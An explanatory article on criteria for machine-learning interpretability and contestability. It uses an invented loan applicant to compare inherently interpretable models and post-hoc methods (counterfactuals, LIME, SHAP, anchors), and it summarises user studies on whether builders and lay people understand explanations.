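# Criteria for the interpretability of machine learning models, and who must be able to evaluate them

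## What does it mean to call a model interpretable?

Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand how a model arrives at its outputs. It matters most when the output determines what happens to a person, such as whether a bank lends to them, an employer interviews them, or a school accuses them of cheating. Researchers, companies and lawmakers all ask for interpretable models without sharing a definition, and much of their disagreement is about whose understanding counts. Some call a model interpretable if its builders can follow an explanation of it, while others want outsiders to be able to examine and dispute that explanation.

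### A refused loan

Petra Lang, an invented applicant, asks a lender for a $10,000 loan. She earns $38,000 a year, owes $15,200 (40% of her income) and has two late payments on her credit record. The lender enters these facts into a model, which estimates her chance of repaying at 64%. The lender requires more than 70%, so it turns her down.

The engineer who maintains the model wants to know whether it works properly or relies on a quirk of the old loan records that will stop holding next year. An auditor, someone outside the team that built the model who examines it against a standard, wants to know whether the lender's claims about it are true. For example, the lender might claim that the model does not use an applicant's neighbourhood as a stand-in for ethnicity. Lang wants to know why the lender refused her and whether it made a mistake, and she wants the loan if it did.

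Lang's income, debts and late payments are *features*, the measured facts that go into the model. The model is a formula, often a very long one. In training, a computer adjusts the numbers inside the formula (the *weights*) until its outputs match what past borrowers did as closely as possible. A trained model is the formula with those numbers fixed. Lang's *score*, the model's output for her, is 64%, and the *decision threshold* is 70%. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, write the lender's rule as "approve if p̂(x) > τ", where x is the features on file, p̂(x) is the model's estimate of the probability of repayment, and τ is the threshold. Both the features and the estimate can be wrong, and even if both were perfect, some people below the threshold would have repaid.

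The lender chooses the threshold rather than having the model learn it. Google's *Attacking discrimination with smarter machine learning* uses a hypothetical bank that earns $300 on a repaid loan and loses $700 on a default. If p is the probability of repayment, a loan breaks even when 300p = 700(1 − p), which gives p = 0.70, the threshold Lang's lender uses. Lowering the threshold approves more people who will default, and raising it rejects more people who would have repaid. Lang could therefore know every number inside the model and still not know whether 70% is a fair threshold.

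### Why a large model is not a rule book

Suppose the lender had used a scorecard instead. Every applicant starts with 50 points, gains one point per $1,000 of income, and loses half a point for each percentage point of debt relative to income and six points for each late payment. The lender approves applicants who score at least 60. Lang scores 50 + 38 − 20 − 12 = 56. She can check this by hand and see that with one late payment instead of two, she would have scored 62 and received the loan. The scorecard is an *inherently interpretable model*, which means it is simple enough that its own rules or weights serve as the explanation. Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2025), in *Trade-offs in Financial AI*, note that scorecards and small decision trees remain common in regulated credit risk because they are easy to audit, though they may predict less well on complicated data.

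Simple parts don't make a model interpretable if there are too many of them. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) gives the example of a rule with a thousand conditions, which is well defined but which no human can meaningfully process. Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025), in *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, make the same point with a scorecard-like formula that adds up 10,000 features. Anyone can look up what a single feature contributes, but knowing that all 10,000 are added together doesn't help a reader understand why the model scores people as it does, unless the features fall into meaningful groups.

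Neural networks are harder still to interpret. They consist of layers of small units, each of which combines the outputs of the layer before. Merry and colleagues consider a tiny network with 37 units and 336 connections. Every unit feeds every unit in the next layer, so the network doesn't divide naturally into parts with separate functions, and there are 2³³⁶, or about 1.4 × 10¹⁰¹, ways to select a subset of connections. That number somewhat overstates the difficulty, since nobody looks for meaningful parts by trying every subset. Researchers instead pick out *circuits*, small parts of a network's internal connections said to produce a given behaviour, by switching pieces off and watching what changes. But large commercial networks have billions of connections. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, wrote in April 2025 that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work",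 and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes the leading companies as still admitting this.

Secrecy is a separate problem from a lack of interpretability. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) treats access, published code, documentation and reproducibility as separate from the ability to analyse what a model computes. Lang's lender, for example, could give her all of the model's weights and she would learn nothing from them.

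Lenders with complex models therefore turn to *post-hoc explanations*, accounts of a model's output that a separate method produces after training. Such a method might report that debt lowered Lang's score more than anything else, or that she would have got the loan with a higher income. Unlike the scorecard, which is the calculation itself, a post-hoc explanation describes a calculation and can describe it badly. Researchers therefore worry about its *faithfulness*, which is how accurately it describes what the model does. The survey *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) says that review papers have universally failed to distinguish explaining a black box from designing an interpretable model.

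Explanations also differ in how much they cover. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) call an explanation global if it concerns the patterns in a model as a whole, and local if it gives the reasons for one decision, such as why a lender rejected a particular loan application. The auditor's question about neighbourhoods is global, so no single applicant's letter can answer it. Lang's question is local, since a model with an excellent overall record can still be wrong about her.

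### Two criteria

Under the *builder's criterion*, a model is interpretable if its developers can understand and use an explanation of how it works, for example to find a bug. Under the *outsider's criterion*, a model is interpretable if people who did not build it, including auditors and *affected persons* such as Lang, can examine, check and dispute an explanation. This explanation comes from the *supplier*, the company or agency that runs the model, which in Lang's case is the lender.

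To meet the outsider's criterion, an explanation must be understandable to the person affected, checkable against the model, and useful for contesting the decision. Suppose the lender writes to Lang that her debts were too high for her income. She understands this but has no way of knowing whether it is true of the model. If the lender published all the weights, an expert could check claims against them, but Lang could not read them. The lender might instead tell her, correctly, that she would have got the loan on an income of $43,000. She can understand that, and an auditor can check it by running the model again with the new figure. But it doesn't help her argue that the refusal was wrong, because it takes the refusal as correct and only advises her on getting a different answer (researchers call this *recourse*). It would help her to learn that one of the two late payments belongs to somebody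 else.

So an explanation that meets the outsider's criterion has to be understandable to its audience, checkable by someone independent, and usable for challenging a decision. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, give a strict version of the last requirement, in which the affected person needs enough information to serve as a basis for demanding that the decision be revoked. They also point out that developers and suppliers have to show that a model is reliable overall, but the burden of proof for an individual decision shifts to the affected person, who has to find the error.

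One person does not have to do all of this. Merry and colleagues split an explanation into a claim and the evidence for it, and compare this to medicine, where a patient can understand that beta-blockers reduce performance anxiety by keeping the heart rate down while a pharmacologist checks the trials. Similarly, Lang could read the claim and an auditor could test it. This seems the right way to make the criterion realistic, but it relies heavily on the checking, which is still weak. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) examines whether interpretability can support credible claims that a model contains no dangerous mechanism when the checker has limited access to it, and judges the problem largely unsolved even for models whose weights are public.

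### How the argument started

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) noted that researchers often called models interpretable without defining the word. He concluded that the term was ill-defined, with no unwritten meaning that everyone agreed on, so these claims only sounded scientific. He argued that "interpretability" refers to several different things.

Some of them are kinds of transparency. A model is *simulatable* if a person can work through every step from the inputs to the output in reasonable time, as Lang can with the scorecard. It is *decomposable* if each input, weight and calculation has an intuitive meaning on its own. *Algorithmic transparency* concerns the training procedure, which might, for example, be proven to settle on a single solution. A linear model with thousands of engineered features is algorithmically transparent but neither simulatable nor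 decomposable, so Lipton denied that linear models or decision trees are interpretable by nature; a large enough one can be less transparent than a compact neural network. Decomposability can also mislead, because the meaning of a weight depends on the model's other features. For example, the weight linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also has features for old age or weak immunity.

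Post-hoc explanation is a separate kind of interpretability. Lipton observed that it is the only kind people offer, since nobody can inspect the brain process behind a banker's decision. He meant this partly as a warning. Admissions officers have cited "leadership" for choices that tracked race or gender, and a developer who tunes explanations until people like them may build a machine that gives similarly misleading ones.

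The paper also contains an early version of the outsider's criterion. Discussing forthcoming European rules, Lipton wrote that a useful explanation would have to rest on falsifiable propositions, and that there must be some way to contest those propositions and change the decision if they are false. Lipton added that little published work addressed contestability. Ten years later, Freiesleben and colleagues still call it comparatively underexplored. The vocabulary is also unsettled. In the interviews for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), seven of fifteen participants thought "explainability" and "interpretability" were interchangeable, and the rest did not.

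Doshi-Velez and Kim tried to make the word measurable. A system is interpretable, on their definition, if it can be explained or presented "in understandable terms to a human". People need it, they argued, when nobody can write down everything they want from a system. A lender may want a fair model and have no formula that captures fairness. Sorting mail by postal code needs no explanations, because the problem is well studied and mistakes are cheap. Where explanations are needed, Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed three ways to evaluate them:

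- *With real users on real tasks.* Loan officers or lawyers work on actual cases, and the researcher measures whether they catch more errors or more discrimination. Explanations written by humans serve as the baseline.
- *With people on simplified tasks.* Lay volunteers choose the better of two explanations, or predict the model's output from an explanation and an input, or work out what would have to change to flip the output.
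- *With proxies and no people at all.* The researcher measures something like the number of features in the model. This makes sense only if earlier experiments with people have shown that the proxy tracks understanding.

The cheaper tests are weaker for Lang's purposes. Volunteers choosing between two explanations may well prefer the false one if it reads better. Asking them to predict the output is a tougher test, since a misleading explanation should produce bad predictions. But only the first kind of study, which tests explanations in a real application, could show whether an explanation helps anyone dispute a decision. Doshi-Velez and Kim had something similar in mind when they suggested a collection of loan discrimination cases in which the system's outputs must help a lawyer. However, they define interpretability in terms of "a human" without specifying which one.

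Sanchez and Yu (2026) propose a stricter standard in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, which grades explanation methods on five tiers. The lowest tier requires an explanation to describe the model faithfully and be relevant to a named group of people with a named task. Higher tiers require review by independent experts, ideally blind and with decoys mixed in, and the highest requires new predictions that hold up in experiments. None of the four methods they graded fully met all five tiers. One of these methods finds a circuit inside a model that grades prostate cancer from pathology reports. Urologists judged the words it highlighted to be diagnostically relevant, but the circuit describes the flow of a computation rather than a clinical rationale, so it remains ambiguous to non-technical people. Yu helped develop all four methods, so the grading was not independent.

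### Interpretable to whom?

Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, said that the question of whether a model is interpretable is incomplete without an audience, and sorted audiences by role. Zhou and Danks (2020), in *Different "Intelligibility" for Different Folks*, went further. They argued that a model has intelligibility, their umbrella term for interpretability and related concepts, only relative to people with particular goals, and that different goals call for different kinds of information.

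Engineers need to know the causal process inside the system because they want to change it. Users need to know what the system is for and when it works. Affected people need to know which inputs made a difference. Someone can know that a system computes x² − y² without knowing whether it squares first and then subtracts, or multiplies (x + y) by (x − y), and for many purposes the method is irrelevant. A deep network can therefore be intelligible to Lang, through test queries with altered inputs, while remaining unintelligible to the engineer. Zhou and Danks also conclude that trade secrets need not prevent intelligibility, since only engineers need the confidential details.

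That last step is premature, because Zhou and Danks sort people by goal rather than job and count anyone who wants to understand the inner workings as an engineer. An auditor checking whether the lender's explanation is faithful will often have that goal, so the lender may have to share the confidential details with outsiders after all. There are also limits to how much interpretability depends on the audience, since no audience could read a rule with a thousand conditions. But the basic claim that it depends on the audience has held up well. *GFGE* (2026), a framework for relating explanation methods to one another, defines interpretability by what "an observer" can understand, and Merry and colleagues include the audience, language and purpose in their definition of an explanation.

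Zhou and Danks accept the awkward consequence that false statements can sometimes make a system more intelligible. These are usually harmless simplifications that leave out what the listener doesn't need. But suppose the lender tells Lang that it refused her application because of her debts, when the real reason was the late payments. The letter is clear, and she might even pay down her debts and get the loan next year. But she would not think to check the late payments, one of which may not be hers. Zhou and Danks could reply that once her goal is to overturn the refusal, the false statement no longer serves that goal and so no longer makes the system more intelligible to her. That reply is consistent, but someone then has to discover that the statement is false, and Lang is in no position to do so.

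## Who uses explanations, and do they understand them?

Tomsett and colleagues distinguish six roles people can have around a machine learning system, and a loan application is one of their examples. At Petra Lang's lender, the roles are roughly as follows.

| Role | Who has it | What they want |
|---|---|---|
| Creator | The engineers who built the model and the company that owns it | To make the model perform better |
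| Operator | The clerk who enters Lang's details and reads off the score | To enter the right data and pass on something useful |
| Executor | The senior staff who set the lending rules | To make good lending decisions |
| Decision-subject | Lang | To know why the lender refused her, and to challenge or change the decision |
| Data-subject | Past borrowers whose records trained the model | To know how their data affects decisions about other people |
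| Examiner | The financial regulator or ombudsman | To check the model against a standard |

Creators need explanations of particular outputs as well as information about the model's workings and training data. Past borrowers never see an output, so only information about the workings and training data helps them. For example, a borrower who asks the lender to delete her record may want to know whether the deletion will change the model. A neural network stays the same until someone retrains it, but a model that compares Lang directly with similar past borrowers changes as soon as the record is deleted.

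The roles also conflict, because the supplier may have a reason to withhold what the affected person wants to know. Lang would like to know how to get a better score, but the lender may worry that applicants who know this will game the model.

Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, object that a role lumps together what people know and what they need. They give the example of a doctor and a patient using a diagnostic model. Both are executors, since the doctor decides what to prescribe and the patient decides whether to go ahead, but they need different explanations because only the doctor has medical training. (Tomsett and colleagues had noticed the problem, and disagreed among themselves about who the executor was.)

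Suresh and colleagues therefore describe people's knowledge and needs separately. Knowledge can be formal (from textbooks), instrumental (skill with tools) or personal (from experience), and it can concern machine learning, the subject matter of the data, or the wider social setting. Needs have three levels: long-term goals (understanding and trusting the model), objectives (such as debugging the model, complying with regulations or contesting a decision), and immediate tasks (such as judging whether one prediction is reliable). The same task can serve several objectives, since spotting a mistaken prediction can help an engineer fix the model or an applicant contest the result.

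This scheme fits Lang's case better than the roles do. She has personal knowledge of the data and no knowledge of machine learning. Only she knows that one of the late payments isn't hers, and no engineer could learn that by studying the model, even though debugging sounds like a job for creators. Roles are still useful for describing access, because knowing about the error doesn't let her see the lender's records.

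### Whom explanations have served

Alan Cooper complained that programmers left in charge of software design it for themselves. Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017) argued in *Explainable AI* that AI researchers were doing the same with explanations. They did what they called a light scan of the reading list for a 2017 workshop on the subject. Of the 14 relevant papers that had a method to evaluate, four evaluated it with data on human behaviour, though a sample this small can't show much.

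Psychologists have found that when people ask why something happened, they usually mean why it happened rather than something else they expected. People also disproportionately prefer simple explanations to more probable ones, so a customer accepting an explanation is weak evidence that it is true.

For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019), Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed about fifty people at roughly thirty organisations about how they used explanations in practice. Some twenty were data scientists who did not yet use explanation tools. In organisations that did use them, the readers were mostly the organisations' own machine learning engineers, who were debugging models before release. Of eight example deployments, five served engineers, three served specialists such as loan officers and content moderators, and none served the people whom the models judged. One of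 the eight gave engineers counterfactual explanations (statements of how the inputs would have had to differ for the decision to change) for a model of access to Medicare.

The interviewees had practical reasons for this. Some methods were too slow to run while a customer waited, and some risked leaking private training data. Explanations often clashed with experts' judgement, sometimes because the model had picked up a coincidental pattern, so some organisations had an expert check explanations before users saw them. Yet an explanation that exposes a coincidental pattern is exactly the kind Lang could use. Most of the organisations that used explanations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that develops good practice for AI, so they were probably more interested in explaining their models than most organisations are.

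Recent surveys suggest that explainability research still rarely involves the people it is meant to help. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Smith and colleagues, 2025) covers 18,254 papers with keywords related to explainability and interpretability. Only 253 contained terms suggesting that people took part in the evaluation, and 128 of those, or 0.7% of the total, reported a human study. *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher figure, 11%, for 617 papers from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024.

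The gap comes largely from what the two surveys counted. Suh and colleagues included any paper with the right keywords and could miss a study described in unexpected terms. Moshkovitz and colleagues first screened for papers that were mainly about explaining models, then had a language model answer questions about each one (it agreed with a human check on 22 of 25 answers). It seems safer to rely on the 11%, at least for machine learning research; Moshkovitz and colleagues left out conferences on human-computer interaction, which publish more user studies. By comparison, 56% of the 617 papers claimed to evaluate faithfulness, meaning how well an explanation matches the model.

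Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Fifteen said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality, a difficulty that the practitioners in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* reported too. Fifteen had trouble explaining results to end users. Eight had either assumed faithfulness or not evaluated it. Still, 26 of the 34 called the methods moderately or significantly helpful.

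Departments within one company have the same trouble. Evite and colleagues interviewed twenty finance professionals in 2025. One had shown a business team charts from SHAP, a post-hoc method that divides a model's output into contributions from each feature. The team was used to the coefficients of older statistical models and could not follow the charts, so the interviewee translated them by hand, sorting the features' effects into linear, inverse and complex. Lang would need at least as much help as a bank's own staff. Another interviewee had a language model put SHAP values into plainer words, which adds a second explanation that may be unfaithful to the first.

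*Policy alone is probably not the solution* (Nahar, Omar and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on whether developers could write explanations for non-developers when told to. The participants were 194 developers on a graduate course, who each spent about eight hours designing explanations for a hypothetical device that screens eye images for damage caused by diabetes. In the first experiment, some developers received a one-sentence policy on explanations and others a detailed list of requirements, with varying statements of the policy's purpose. These variations made little difference, and many developers ignored the policy. In the second, the researchers enforced the policy and specified that the handbook was for nurses and volunteers and the handout for patients. More developers then nominally complied, but most of the explanations still didn't suit nurses or patients, and the most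 common fault was that they were written for other developers.

These developers had a few hours' training in explanation techniques and none in talking to patients, so a supplier with professional designers might do better. Nahar and colleagues reply that most projects have no such specialists. They also report that end users tend not to want technical explanations and would rather know that a model is in use, what data it relies on, and what audits third parties have done. A clinical case study, *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), similarly found that trustworthiness did not depend solely on explaining a system's inner workings. This fits the idea that Lang could read a claim and leave an auditor to test it.

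### Do builders understand their own tools?

Explanations mostly go to the people who build models, so those people at least should understand them. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) tested whether they do by tampering with a dataset. They used 1994 US census records and a model that predicts whether someone earned more than $50,000. For a tenth of the high earners, they replaced the age with 38, the average, as a careless analyst might do with missing values. The model's predictions then spiked at age 38.

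Eleven data scientists at a large technology company explored the data and a model with one of two tools. Five used SHAP, and six used a generalised additive model, which is inherently interpretable and adds up a separate curve for each feature. The researchers had built in six problems and gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion. Even so, participants found only 2.5 of the six on average, and four of the eleven caught the problem with age. One participant said of the spike at age 38, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, participants rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

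The researchers then surveyed 197 data scientists, and showed about half of them charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. These participants had less confidence in the model, but rated it about as ready for deployment as the others did. When asked what the score in a chart of a single prediction represented, 5.6% of participants answered accurately and more than half did not understand it at all. People with more machine learning experience read the charts better and were more reluctant to deploy the model. Participants also read the additive model's charts more accurately than SHAP's, which is a point in favour of inherently interpretable models, though the study compared only two software packages.

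In *Interpretability Gone Bad*, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) found that a tool people misread can be worse than no tool. They ran a preregistered experiment with 119 practitioners. Everyone answered five multiple-choice questions about a version of the same census data and a model trained on it. One group of 25 worked in an ordinary programming notebook, and the others each had one of four interpretability tools.

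| | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No interpretability tool | 59% | 20 minutes |
| Static charts (two tools) | 42–44% | 4–5 minutes |
| Interactive dashboards (two tools) | 41–42% | 3–5 minutes |

Kaur and colleagues think the tools encouraged people to settle for the first answer that looked good enough. Experience with machine learning didn't prevent this. The researchers had expected the interactive dashboards to make people think harder, but participants found them laborious and did no better with them.

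The group without tools still received some code for calculating which features mattered, and links to more, so the experiment compares explanations that people had to work for with explanations that appeared on the screen. People did worse with the second kind, which is the kind that suppliers are likely to buy. The result therefore doesn't show that practitioners are better off without explanations. The researchers also wrote one wrong option per question to look right to someone glancing at the charts, which may have hurt the groups with ready-made charts more.

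The two studies found opposite relationships between confidence and accuracy. In 2020, people who were more confident that they understood the charts read them more accurately (a correlation of 0.49). In 2024, people who were more confident in their answers were less accurate (−0.25). Part of the second result may come from the group without tools, who were both more accurate and less confident. The questions also differed, and people may be better at judging whether they can read a chart than whether their conclusion about the model is right, though neither experiment tested this directly.

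### Do lay users understand them?

The best-known danger for lay users is that an explanation makes them trust a model too much. The review *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes an experiment by Bansal and colleagues (2021) with over 1,500 participants. Those who saw an explanation with each recommendation were more likely to accept the recommendation, even when it was wrong. People and the model together still outperformed the model alone. But the same effect would harm Lang if it made her loan officer more likely to accept a mistaken refusal.

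Showing people more of the model doesn't necessarily help. Kaur and colleagues summarise experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which people found it easier to work out the output of a model with few features, but were no more willing to follow its predictions. Too much transparency could overload people with information and lead them to follow the model when it was wrong.

A second danger is that people feel they understand when they don't. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth, after work by Rozenblit and Keil, whose participants thought they knew how a zipper works until they had to explain it. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) connects this to Chromik and colleagues' finding that users who read explanations of a model felt they understood its behaviour but were poor at predicting its decisions in new cases.

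Many studies still measure how well people feel they understand an explanation. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) found that explanations written by a language model moderately raised end users' perceived understanding (a standardised effect of 0.47) and also raised their trust. Given what Chromik and colleagues found, actual understanding could have risen, fallen or stayed the same. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), people made loan decisions with AI assistance, and reported understanding differed between those who saw feature-based explanations and those who saw counterfactual ones. Twelve participants described rule-based explanations as useful and easy to understand. This is useful to someone designing a letter to Lang, but it doesn't show that anyone who read the rules could catch a bad decision.

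*Conversational Explanations* (2025) has a better design because it compares participants' understanding with how well they felt they understood. To test their understanding, it showed them explanations from three image classifiers and asked them to pick the one that would be most accurate on new data. Separate questions covered how well they felt they understood. A 2024 survey of user studies by Rong and colleagues found that results on trust, usability, understanding and performance were often inconsistent.

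### Testing for understanding

Asking developers whether they understand an explanation is a poor test of whether a model meets the builder's criterion. A better test is a task they can fail, such as predicting the model's output for a new applicant or finding a planted error. Suppose whoever prepared the lender's old records had filled in missing incomes with $38,000, which is Lang's income. The model might then treat applicants with exactly that income oddly, and a chart of income against predicted repayment would show a kink there. An engineer who thinks up a reason for the kink will feel that he understands the model, even if he never checks the records and finds the actual cause.

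Seven of the eleven data scientists in the 2020 study failed the builder's criterion on the age problem. Only five had used SHAP, so at least two of the seven missed the problem while working with an inherently interpretable model. Builders are more likely to understand a simple model, but someone still has to test whether they do.

The same applies to affected persons, who are less able to catch their mistakes. An engineer who misreads a chart can change an input, run the model again and discover the mistake. Lang has only the lender's letter and cannot run the model.

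## What do explanation methods say about a single decision?

The model that refused Lang is too long to work through by hand, which makes it hard to tell a good explanation of it from a bad one. Suppose that she later applies to a second lender, in Europe, whose model is short enough to check explanations against. By then she earns €40,000 a year, owes €20,000 (a debt ratio of 0.5) and has one late payment on her record. The lender computes a score:

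s = −1 + 0.05 × income (in thousands of euros) − 3 × debt ratio − 0.8 × late payments

It then converts the score into an estimated chance of repayment, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), and grants the loan if p exceeds 0.5, which happens exactly when s is above zero. For Lang, s = −1 + 2 − 1.5 − 0.8 = −1.3, so p is about 0.21 and the lender turns her down.

### Reading the formula

This model, a logistic regression, is inherently interpretable. Each extra €1,000 of income adds 0.05 to any applicant's score, and each late payment subtracts 0.8. The effect on the estimated chance of repayment depends on the applicant's score. Lang's late payment lowers her chance by about 16 percentage points, but a late payment would lower the chance of an applicant with a score of 4 by only about two points.

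Readers can't rank the features' importance by their weights without considering the units. The debt ratio has the largest weight (3), but that is the effect of going from no debts to debts worth a full year's income, whereas the weight on income is the effect of an extra €1,000.

If the lender publishes the formula, Lang can redo the sum and notice any error in her income. An auditor can test whether the formula reproduces the lender's decisions. Neither can tell from the formula whether a late payment should lower the score by 0.8 points. That depends on how past borrowers behaved, and an engineer with the repayment records could check it.

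### Counterfactual explanations

Most people will never read a model, and Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, argued that they don't need to. They proposed giving people counterfactual explanations instead. To find Lang's, change one feature at a time, hold the others constant and solve for s > 0:

- *Income.* 0.05 × income must exceed 3.3, so she needs more than €66,000.
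- *Debt ratio.* 3 × debt ratio must be less than 0.2, so the ratio has to fall below about 0.067, or roughly €2,700 of debt at her present income.
- *Late payments.* No number works. With none at all, her score would still be −0.5.

For a model with hundreds of features, a computer has to search. Wachter and colleagues have it look for an altered applicant x′ that minimises

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

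where x is the real applicant, f(x′) is the model's output for the altered one, y′ is the output she wants, and d measures how far apart the two applicants are. The computer raises λ, the penalty for missing the desired output, until x′ gets close enough to it. The result is roughly the smallest change that does the job.

Which change is smallest depends on d. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each feature by that feature's typical spread among applicants and adding up the results. Suppose the typical spread is €10,000 for income and 0.1 for the debt ratio. Lang's income counterfactual is then 2.6 units away and her debt counterfactual 4.3, so the lender would tell her about income. If debt ratios varied twice as much, the debt counterfactual would be 2.2 units away and the lender would tell her about debt instead.

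A poorly chosen d produces nonsensical counterfactuals. If d is the sum of the squared raw changes, Lang's counterfactual has her earning €7 more, cutting her debt ratio to 0.10 and having 0.89 late payments. Wachter and colleagues had this problem with a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. The data coded race as 0 or 1, but the counterfactuals contained values such as 0.3 and −0.4. When the researchers forced race to be 0 or 1, one student's counterfactual had an earlier grade average of −1.6. Rescaling the features kept the grades within a sensible range.

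In the same experiment, the counterfactuals for Black students changed their race to white, which gives an auditor evidence that the network's predictions depended on race. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race was irrelevant. So even if none of the letters an auditor collects mention neighbourhoods, the lender may still be using them in its decisions.

Holding everything else constant can also mislead. Lang's debt ratio is her debts divided by her income, so it falls when she earns more. The figure of €66,000 is correct if that ratio stays fixed. But a raise would probably leave her debts at €20,000, and she would then need an income of only about €57,000 to get the loan.

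### LIME

Counterfactuals describe a single alternative. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, describes how the model behaves in the whole neighbourhood of a case. For a table of numbers like Lang's, it works as follows:

1. Generate many variations on Lang, with somewhat different incomes, debts and late payments.
2. Run the model on each one.
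3. Give each variation z a weight π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from Lang and σ sets how wide the neighbourhood is.
4. Fit a simple linear model g that minimises Σ π(z)(f(z) − g(z))², usually with a cap on the number of features.

The weights of g are the explanation. If the neighbourhood is very small, g's weight for each feature is the weight in the lender's formula multiplied by p(1 − p), or about 0.168. Each extra €1,000 then raises Lang's chance of repayment by 0.84 percentage points, each extra 0.1 on her debt ratio lowers it by 5 points, and each late payment lowers it by 13.5 points.

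These figures are accurate for small changes. But if Lang used them to work out what income would bring her to 50%, she would get €74,000 instead of the correct €66,000, because the true curve gets steeper as it approaches 50%. LIME would have recovered the formula exactly if the engineer had applied it to s instead of p. So even for this model, LIME's accuracy depends on which output someone chooses to explain.

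Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation where a model curves sharply near the case. They suggest estimating the error on the generated variations and reporting it to the user. Freiesleben and colleagues define this error as the average squared difference between g and the model in the neighbourhood. Lang would need a figure like this, put into plain words, to know how far to trust the explanation.

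LIME can be very useful to engineers without that precision. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that sorted online posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME showed that the classifier was relying on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. Anyone who reads this explanation can see that the classifier will fail on other data, even if the exact weights in the explanation are wrong.

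LIME works by running the model many times and needs no access to its internals. Explaining one prediction from a model made of 1,000 decision trees, using 5,000 variations of the input, took under three seconds on a laptop. An auditor with permission to run the lender's model could do the same, but Lang could not.

### Shapley values

Shapley values, the basis of SHAP, instead explain why Lang's score differs from somebody else's. For example, an average applicant with an income of €50,000, a debt ratio of 0.3 and 0.5 late payments scores 0.2, which is enough for a loan, while Lang scores −1.3. The method divides the gap of −1.5 among the features.

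| Feature | Average applicant | Lang | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income (thousands of euros) | 50 | 40 | 0.05 × (40 − 50) = −0.5 |
| Debt ratio | 0.3 | 0.5 | −3 × (0.5 − 0.3) = −0.6 |
| Late payments | 0.5 | 1 | −0.8 × (1 − 0.5) = −0.4 |
| Total | | | −1.5 |

This shortcut, the weight times the difference from the average, works because each feature has a fixed effect on the score. The chance of repayment is harder to divide. Start with the average applicant, at 55.0%, and switch the features to Lang's values one by one. If income goes first, the chance falls by 12.4 percentage points; if it goes last, it falls by 9.6. A Shapley value is the average over all possible orders:

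φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here M is the number of features, S is a set of features already switched to Lang's values, and v(S) is the model's output after that switch. The sum runs over every set S that leaves out feature i, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. For Lang, income contributes −11.2 percentage points, debt −13.5 and late payments −8.9. Together they lower the output from the average applicant's 55.0% to her 21.4%.

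Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that this is the only way to divide an output into a sum of contributions that meets three conditions. First, the contributions must add up to the output. Second, a missing feature must get zero. Third, if the model changes so that a feature's effect grows or stays the same whichever other features are present, its contribution must not shrink.

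The theorem doesn't specify which group to compare Lang with, and a lender that used a different group would get different contributions. The shortcut for linear models also assumes that the features are independent, but debt ratio and income aren't. Finally, the number of sets grows quickly, from eight with three features to over a billion with thirty, so software usually estimates the values by sampling.

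The contributions in the table explain how far Lang's score is from the average applicant's, not how far it is from the threshold. Because debt contributed most to the gap, she might easily take the table as advice and expect to get the loan once she brings her debts down to the average. Her score would then be −0.7. Even with an average income as well, she would score −0.2 and the lender would still refuse her.

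### Anchors

A reader can't tell which other cases a LIME explanation applies to. To fix this, *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) replaces the linear model with a rule, called an anchor. An anchor is a set of conditions that the applicant meets. Similar applicants who also meet them nearly always get the same decision, whatever their other features.

One anchor for Lang is "income of at most €40,000 and a debt ratio of at least 0.5". The highest-scoring applicant who fits this rule has Lang's income and debt ratio, has no late payments, and scores −0.5. The lender therefore refuses everyone who fits the rule.

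The computer generates variations on the applicant and uses them to estimate a rule's precision and coverage. *Precision* is how often variations that fit the rule get the same decision as the applicant; Ribeiro and colleagues required 95%. *Coverage* is the share of all variations that fit the rule. Among the rules that are precise enough, the computer looks for the one with the greatest coverage.

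In the simplest version of the search, the computer starts with an empty rule and repeatedly adds the condition that gives the highest precision. "Income of at most €40,000" may not be precise enough as a rule for Lang, because the lender approves some applicants on that income who have small debts and no late payments. Adding the condition on debt excludes those applicants.

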